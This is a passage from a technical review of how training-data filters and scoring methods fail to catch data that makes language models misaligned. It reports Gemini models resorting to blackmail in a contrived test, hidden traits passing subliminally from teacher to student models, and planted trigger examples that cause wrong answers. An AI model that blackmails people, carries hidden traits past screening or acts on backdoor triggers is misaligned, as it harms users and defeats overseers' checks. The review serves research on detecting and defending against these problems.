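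| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between models that don't share weights, but number data usually transmits little of them in that case. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no clear transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction at 7 billion parameters.

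Traits pass more readily between unrelated models when the training data contains more information. Tang and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as developers often do when they copy a large model into a smaller one. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that sentiment passes between model families through normal-looking text. Gisler and colleagues point out that such text still contained associations with the trait after filtering, so a better filter might have caught them.

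### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass through text whose meaning they controlled. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, then had it write many paraphrases of 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They kept only the paraphrases that a judge model rated as almost perfectly faithful. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, finetuned on 10,000 of these, chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. In tests with other animals, the gain was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls.

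The teachers then paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students still came to prefer dolphins by 18.1 points and eagles by 12.8. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so mentioning the animals wasn't the cause. According to a second judge and a manual check, the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the insult in only about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases.

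A content score would get the direction of this effect wrong, because any sensible scoring model would rate a set of insults to dolphins as likely to reduce a trained model's preference for dolphins. The experiment tested only one model and only harmless preferences, and no human raters checked whether the paraphrases were faithful.

### Why dropping Gemini's answers didn't work

Filters can also fail on ordinary finetuning data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) studied three traits of Gemini models, which express distress when a user repeatedly tells them they are wrong, doubt that the year is really 2026, and resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team had already found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and supervised finetuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning,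 so the finetuning data was an obvious place to intervene.

The team considered several reasons why a trait might survive filtering. Some examples may show the trait too mildly for a filter to detect, or the trait may pass subliminally. The model may infer from the remaining examples what sort of assistant it is, and adopt the rest of that assistant's character. The choice of prompts may encourage the trait or leave the behaviour unspecified. Pretraining may already have established the trait.

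To narrow down the causes of date doubt, blackmail and distress, researchers finetuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. The finetuned model still doubted the date and blackmailed when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when it was trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from other companies' models. Distress declined with the new prompts and hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

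They then looked for the prompts responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and in 540 at least one involved role-play. When they replaced only Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's, the date confusion went away. Doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Dropping these prompts instead had almost no effect on either trait.

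A score that picked out exactly these prompts would have shown where better answers were needed, but it would have been useless for filtering. This is probably because dropping the prompts leaves the model to generalize from Gemini's other answers, while a different teacher's answers give it other behavior to learn. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of removing Gemini's answers from that of adding Olmo's. Olmo also rarely identified the opportunity for blackmail, so some of the improvement may reflect lower ability rather than better values.

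Google DeepMind counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Tang and colleagues weakened that argument by finding that traits can pass between models with different starting weights. But a subliminal explanation is less necessary when the answers are prose, because Gemini's answers to role-play prompts may teach a model to play a part readily, including in the blackmail scenario.

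### Good advice in the wrong place

In other cases the teacher has no bad trait. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) finetuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on sets of about 1,000 appropriate answers. In one set, the answers advised people to keep and share research data. In another, they chose animals for breeding by sex. In a third, they described dangerous acts in settings where such acts really occur, such as animals leaping from cliffs.

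The models then applied the same behaviour where it was wrong. After training on the research data, they gave bad answers to 12 to 31% of questions about users' private data, compared with 0.2 to 2.4% before. After training on the breeding examples, they gave bad answers to 29 to 51% of questions about men and women, compared with at most 3.4% before. The models did about as well as before on general tests of alignment, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

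According to Bakman and colleagues, this happens because questions from the training set and the sensitive setting produce similar activations, so finetuning shifts both in the same direction. When they reduced that similarity during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases. This suggests scoring data by how close its questions are to a list of sensitive ones in the target model's activations. But the developer would need to know which sensitive questions to list.

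The best remedy tested was adding about 50 good answers to questions about private data, which brought the error rate back to its original level. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help.

These rates probably overstate the risk from ordinary data, because every training example taught the same behaviour and the researchers wrote the test questions to match. They found a weaker effect in the Dolly collection, using 391 examples that choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these made models more likely to choose between groups of people, for example when asked which job applicants are unreliable. The increase was larger than with 391 random Dolly examples, so the general damage to safety from finetuning on Dolly doesn't fully explain it.

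### Training a model to state what it believes is false

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found in *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) that misalignment can depend on what the target model believes. They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, one mild trivia error places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extreme one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the model was finetuned on wrong mathematics answers, the share of its answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned rose from 4% with the mildest errors to more than 60% with the worst.

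The second experiment is more informative, since more absurd answers might do more damage for reasons unrelated to belief. It taught the model one false fact at a time. For each of 12 facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, the researchers made two sets of answers asserting the same falsehood. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to be incorrect and never admit it. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before finetuning.

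After training, they used a probe for truthfulness to measure how much the model still believed the real fact:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated text. For the models trained on deliberately incorrect answers, surviving belief had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment, leaving out one outlier about Pluto. The answers based on an imagined world did less damage for at least 11 of the 12 facts.

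None of the filters tested identified which set was more harmful. Llama Guard and GPT-4o flagged at most about 2% of the examples in either set, but at least 76% of those in sets of bad medical and financial advice. Persona vectors, the trait directions that other researchers have used to screen finetuning data, gave the two sets similar scores on most traits. A classifier based on word counts could tell the two sets apart with 89% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 60% on a fact it hadn't been trained on.

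Subliminal learning might explain part of the difference, because the teacher and student had the same weights. The model wrote both sets of its own training answers, one of them under an instruction to deceive. Having an unrelated model write both sets would show how much of the effect comes from the teacher rather than the student's beliefs.

### Can a small model score a conflict of beliefs?

If belief is the cause, a small scoring model can help only when it has learned the same facts as the target. Suppose a dataset gives the wrong year for an obscure treaty. The target gives the right year a probability of 95%, while the small model divides its probability evenly among four options. The small model then doesn't flag the wrong year, even though the target gives it a probability of at most 5%. Larger models have usually learned more facts, so such misses should become more common as the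 gap in size grows. A scoring model can also wrongly flag a correct claim because what it learned is out of date.

A small model may do better on well-known facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran their 20 sets of wrong answers through Qwen2.5 7B and found that, within each subject, its dishonesty score generally rose as the answers became more wrong (median rank correlation 0.80). But across all 20 sets, the correlation between dishonesty and measured misalignment was only 0.05. They don't state which model's misalignment they used, so this may not be a test of transfer.

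A developer could have the small model extract the claims from a dataset and then prompt the target model to judge whether each is true, which takes far less compute than training. This would find the claims that conflict with the target's judgments before finetuning. It couldn't distinguish the two sets of Brexit answers, because they make the same claim and differ in how far training on them shifts the target's position.

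Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that training a model on a true update could do the same harm as training it on a falsehood if the update contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. But they only trained models on false claims that contradicted a belief. They excluded events after the model's training cutoff because the model had no belief for the data to contradict.

### Tracking sources and testing the teacher

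In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. If content scores are not enough, Gisler and colleagues suggest also recording which model wrote each example and testing that model, the teacher, directly for unwanted traits. One test of a teacher covers everything it writes, and the Gemini results show that changing the teacher can work when filtering its answers does not.

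The test has to be broad, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire both the teacher's trait and related ones. The strength of a trait in the teacher also only imperfectly predicts what its students acquire. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents containing statements of love for bears. When the statements came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers liked bears about as much, but their students picked up much less of the preference.

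Records of which models produced the training data would need to go back more than one generation of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models on one another's output and found that once a trait had reached the first student, it faded only slowly. Nobody has such records for web text, much of which now comes from unknown models.

### Scoring whole datasets

A signal too weak to detect in one example may be clear across thousands. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ordinary number lists from those of a teacher model with a preference for pandas, and its AUROC was only 0.53. If the scores for both kinds of list follow bell curves of equal width, their averages differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The average score of 10,000 lists has a standard error of a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the difference would be clear,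 provided the 0.53 isn't due to chance. But a developer would need comparison lists from the same model without the trait, and would need to know which trait to look for.

Tang and colleagues give more direct evidence that the dataset as a whole carries part of the signal. They replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Correcting the frequencies may not remove the trait, since *A balloon effect* (2026) found that blocking one channel leaves the trait in others.

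Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, an October paper, describe a method called STIFLE that doesn't require knowing the trait. The developer has one teacher write several datasets for different tasks and finetunes a copy of the same base model on each. The skills learned should differ from task to task, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in nearly the same way each time. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S describes how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated trait direction is

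û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

For example, suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 along the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the average mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill, so the result mostly reflects the trait.

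The developer can then amplify the change along the direction û and see what the model starts to talk about. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, this revealed the teacher's favourite animal, and removing û suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The formula always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no trait. A person has to interpret the result, since the direction could just as well reflect a harmless stylistic habit shared by all the datasets. The method also requires several finetuning runs, and a small model probably couldn't replace the target in them because traits pass only weakly between models with different starting weights. The method would reveal a problem with the teacher but wouldn't identify which examples to remove.

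None of these checks would have caught the context confusion from Dolly, because people wrote that data and there is no teacher model to test. Bakman and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the finetuned model itself, including in settings that don't appear in the training data.

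## How to find out that a ranking is wrong

A developer can check a ranking by reading a few thousand documents or by training dozens of models. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most labor and compute.

### Reading what the filter removed and what it kept

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 0.1% are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

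| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 |

The filter removes about 11 million documents, and only 8.7% of them are harmful. If the same classifier were tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, 99% of the documents it flagged would be harmful. Reading a few hundred of the removed documents is enough to discover that most of them are harmless.

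Losing 1% of the harmless text is often acceptable. The 50,000 harmful documents still in the corpus may matter more, and the removed documents contain no trace of them. To estimate recall, the developer needs random samples from both sides of the threshold, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes. The estimate is

recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀),

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of documents removed and kept, and p₁ and p₀ are the harmful shares of the two samples.

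p₀ is hard to estimate because only about one kept document in 20,000 is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none. If a sample of n documents contains no harmful ones, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 3/n. For 1,000 documents, that limit is 0.3%, which would allow for 3 million missed documents and a recall of 24%.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the variance of a recall estimate from a random sample of the whole corpus as R(1 − R) / (Nε), where R is recall, N is the number of labelled documents and ε is the share of documents in the corpus that are harmful. If recall is 95% and 0.1% of documents are harmful, a standard error of 2 percentage points requires about 119,000 labelled documents.

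Sampling by score can reduce this number. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends sorting items into bands with a classifier, having people label a random sample from each band, and weighting the results by the size of the bands. The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because the labels come from people. Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 missed documents are among the 10 million that scored just below the threshold. A sample of 5,000 from that band should contain about 20 of them. But if a sample of 5,000 from the rest of the corpus contained no harmful documents, the rest could still hold almost 600,000 of them. The method therefore works much better for harmful documents just below the threshold than for those with very low scores.

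The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If readers mislabel one in a thousand harmless documents as harmful, they will report about 20 false misses for every real one. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

Even a perfect audit tests only agreement, which can be a poor guide to how the data affects a trained model. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes a classifier that found a statistically real signal in synthetic data for reinforcement learning. A model could have used the signal as a shortcut to the right answers, but after training there was no measurable difference in how much models relied on it.

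### Scoring the data twice

Some scores change when a developer repeats the calculation. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of two images. One of the images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

Noise of this kind makes two rankings look less alike than they are. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that isn't noise. A developer can estimate it by scoring the data with two random seeds and computing the correlation. If the noise in two rankings is independent, then

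observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Suppose the rankings from a small and a large model correlate at 0.45, and each ranking has a reliability of 0.8. Without noise, the correlation would be about 0.45 / 0.8 = 0.56. A correction of about this size would suit Paulo and colleagues' influence scores on bad advice, which had a reliability of around 0.8.

The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and only approximate for rank correlation. It also becomes unstable when the scores are very noisy. With reliabilities of 0.3, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of 1.5, which is impossible.

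The correction explains some of the disagreement but doesn't improve either ranking, whereas averaging scores over several seeds does. The average of k scores, each with reliability ρ, has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so averaging over four seeds raises a reliability of 0.8 to 0.94. But averaging only reduces errors that vary from seed to seed. For example, scores that always rise with document length give the same ranking for every seed, and that ranking may be useless.

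Panda and colleagues point out that there may be no single correct ranking. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. The average effects are the same. A developer who trains once should remove the first, but one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

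### How many runs a removal test needs

The results of a removal test vary from one training run to the next. If their standard deviation is σ, the number of runs needed in each arm (the filtered models and the random control) to detect a difference of Δ is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*). Suppose attack success has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs (an invented figure) and the developer wants to detect a change of 5 points. Then n = 2 × 7.84 × 16 / 25, or about ten runs per arm. Detecting a change of 2.5 points would take about forty.

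Many published removal tests used one to three runs per dataset. With three runs per arm and the same variation, a real 5-point effect would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time, so a null result would be weak evidence against such an effect. Only differences above 6.4 points would be significant, so every significant estimate would exaggerate the 5-point effect.

Pairing each filtered model with a control model that shares its random seed and data order can cancel out some of the variation between runs. When half of the variance is common to both models in a pair, five pairs are enough instead of ten. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* compared 75 pairs of models, one trained without the most influential sentences and the other without a matched random group of the same size. In all 75 pairs, accuracy fell further without the influential sentences. This still held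 when the researchers compared the models after 40 passes through the data instead of at the checkpoints they had selected.

The choice of control matters as much as the number of runs. If a score favours long answers, removing the highest-scored examples also shortens the dataset's average answer, and comparing against an ordinary random control won't show whether length caused the difference in results. The developer can add a control that removes random examples of the same lengths. A removal test doesn't check how the examples are ordered within the removed group or among the rest, so Paulo and colleagues also trained on ten separate bands of influence.

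### Choosing a measure that can separate datasets

The number of runs needed depends on the ratio of the effect to the noise. A measure with twice the ratio needs a quarter of the runs, so it makes sense to choose the measure before training anything. *Signal and Noise* gives a way to choose one, based on 30 benchmarks and several hundred language models.

The researchers define a benchmark's *signal* as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its *noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. If models trained on different datasets score between 40 and 50, and a typical model's score fluctuates by 0.5 points near the end of training, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 10 / 0.5 = 20.

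Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small models rank correctly. Signal alone and noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but the models' scores on it are also close together.

Checkpoint noise takes no extra training to measure. To test whether it predicts the variation between runs, the researchers trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer with a single trained model can therefore roughly estimate which benchmarks are too noisy to use.

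Three changes improved the benchmarks:

- **Using fewer subjects.** Ranking datasets by the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios, instead of all 57, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Half of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.
- **Averaging checkpoints.** This raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%.
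- **Measuring prediction instead of success.** On a set of mathematics problems, decision accuracy rose from 51% to 90% when the researchers measured how well models predicted the text of the correct solution. The 90% refers to the order of the large models on this same measure, not to how many problems they solved.

Signal depends only on the two most extreme models, so when comparing filters, one terrible dataset can give a benchmark a high ratio even if the benchmark can't separate the other datasets. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code, but not safety. A test of values could have a high ratio and still measure the wrong thing. For example, Chen and colleagues' filter reduced misaligned multiple-choice answers but brought no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

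### Repeating the test at several sizes

A removal test at one target size can't show whether the benefit grows or shrinks as the target model gets larger. To find out, the developer has to repeat the test at several target sizes with the same data and scores. When Khaddaj and colleagues selected text for a language model, they varied the size of the scoring model but not the target, so their results can't show such a trend.

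Estimating how a filter's benefit changes with model size takes more runs than it may seem. Suppose a filter beats random removal by 12 points at 1 billion parameters, 9 points at 3 billion and 6 points at 10 billion. The benefit appears to fall by 3 points with each threefold increase in size and would reach zero at about 100 billion. With three runs per arm and the same 4-point variation as before, the 95% interval for the change per threefold increase extends from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of 1.5, so the data would be consistent with a benefit that doesn't shrink at all.

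With ten runs per arm, or sixty in total, the developer could be fairly sure that the benefit is shrinking. The forecast for 100 billion parameters would still have an interval of about 8 points either way, even if the trend stays straight. If a behaviour first appears at 50 billion parameters, the forecast would be useless.

The direction of a trend can also depend on the units. If filtering lowers misalignment from 10% to 5% in a small model and from 40% to 30% in a large one, the benefit in the large model is twice as big in percentage points but half as big relative to the starting rate. For a developer who needs to keep misalignment below some limit, the relevant figure is the 30% that remains in the large model.

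### Planting examples with a known effect

Researchers can also add examples known to cause a certain behaviour, then check whether the score ranks them near the top. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that this complements removal, because removing a group shows that the group matters but not that it contains the examples that caused the behaviour.

The largest comparison of this kind for unsafe data is in *DATE-LM*, a July 2025 benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues. They mixed 10,000 harmless UltraChat conversations with 66 to 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench. They confirmed that adding the unsafe examples made models less safe, then scored the training examples with plain safety classifiers and with methods that compare each training example with 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. One of these methods, LESS,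 compares gradients, while another compares only activations.

In a second version, they added 66 to 121 harmless look-alikes, such as polite refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three datasets. This area is roughly the average share of flagged examples that are unsafe as the threshold for flagging is lowered. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores less than 0.01.

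| Method | Scoring model | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Safety classifier | Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Gradients (LESS) | Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| Gradients (LESS) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Influence (EK-FAC) | Pythia 1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |

When the data contained no look-alikes, comparing activations in the 8-billion-parameter model identified unsafe examples almost perfectly, and gradient methods using the 1-billion-parameter models found every JailbreakBench example. With look-alikes added, the two classifiers clearly outperformed the other methods, which had partly been detecting the subject and style that unsafe examples share with refusals. Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter had the same problem with real data and removed many examples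 that taught models to refuse.

Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 highest-scored examples and retrained, though only without look-alikes. For all three models and all three datasets, attack success was lower after filtering with LESS than with WildGuard or two other methods, even though WildGuard was usually better at finding unsafe examples. This consistency is good evidence that a method can be better at finding unsafe examples but reduce attack success less when used to filter them.

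The sizes of the differences are less reliable. On ToxicChat, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 40.7% of the time with all the unsafe examples in the training data, 32.0% with none of them, and 22.7% after removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest. Removing 30 examples shouldn't help more than removing all 97 unsafe ones, so chance probably accounts for several points. The researchers averaged over repeated answers rather than repeated training runs, and they didn't compare the results with removing examples at random.

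Influence methods did better when the text gave fewer clues. In another test, *DATE-LM* planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing "Microsoft" with "Google" in some answers, and tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions where it consistently repeated the errors. The researchers then removed the ten examples ranked most relevant to each fact and retrained the model. It still repeated the errors 27% of the time when a word-matching search had chosen the examples, but 1% of the time when gradient similarity had. With LESS, a close relative of gradient similarity, the figure was 23%.

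Planted examples can also show which measure of the behaviour to use. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3 8B on science questions and planted examples that taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Other examples contained the trigger in a different context and had correct answers. TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities over the course of training, scored 0.87 when it measured the effect on the answer, but 0.10, no better than chance, when it measured the effect on the model's explanation. Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

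A near-perfect score on planted data may only mean that the test was easy. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on a mixture of harmful examples and ordinary Alpaca data. It reports that 99.6% of the method's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 0.3% for another influence method. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but the test included no harmless examples deliberately made to resemble the harmful ones.

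Results are also imprecise when few examples are planted. Panda and colleagues added 50 subtly negative instructions about Joe Biden to a finetuning set. Their method placed more than 60% of them in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. With 50 examples, the standard error of each figure is about 7 percentage points.

The best examples to plant would be those whose effect is hard to guess from the text. For example, a developer could plant the insults to dolphins from Gisler and colleagues, which a content score should get wrong. If a score gets them right, it reflects something about the effect of training, although only for that one trait.

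### When the judge and the scoring model make the same mistakes

Most of these tests end with a language model judging the trained model's answers. If the judge and the scoring model overlook the same kind of harm, a bad filter can look good.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are bluntly harmful before filtering and another 10% are harmful but polite. The scoring model recognizes only blunt harm, so the filter reduces the bluntly harmful answers to 2% and leaves the polite ones at 10%. The judge catches 95% of blunt harm and 20% of polite harm, and never flags a harmless answer.

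| | True rate before | True rate after | Judge's rate before | Judge's rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10% | 2% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Polite | 10% | 10% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Total | 20% | 12% | 11.5% | 3.9% |

Harm fell by 40%, but the judge's scores show a fall of 66%. More training runs would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

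n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

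Choosing a different type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges also overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. A small target model could therefore look better than a large one partly because of the judge.

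If the developer knows how often the judge errs, they can correct for it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. In the simplest version, with q as the share of answers the judge flags,

true rate = (q − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

But filtering can change these error rates. In the example above, the judge catches 57.5% of the harmful answers before filtering and 32.5% afterwards, because most of the remaining harmful answers are polite. Correcting the 3.9% measured after filtering with the catch rate from before filtering gives 3.9 / 0.575, or 6.8%, but the true rate is 12%.

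People therefore need to label separate samples of answers from the filtered models and the control models. Both samples must include answers the judge passed as harmless, for the same reason an audit of a filter must include documents it kept. Fortunately, harmful answers are usually much more common in these tests than harmful documents are in a web corpus. In the example, about 8% of the filtered models' answers that the judge passed are harmful, so a random sample of 200 of these should contain about 17 harmful ones.
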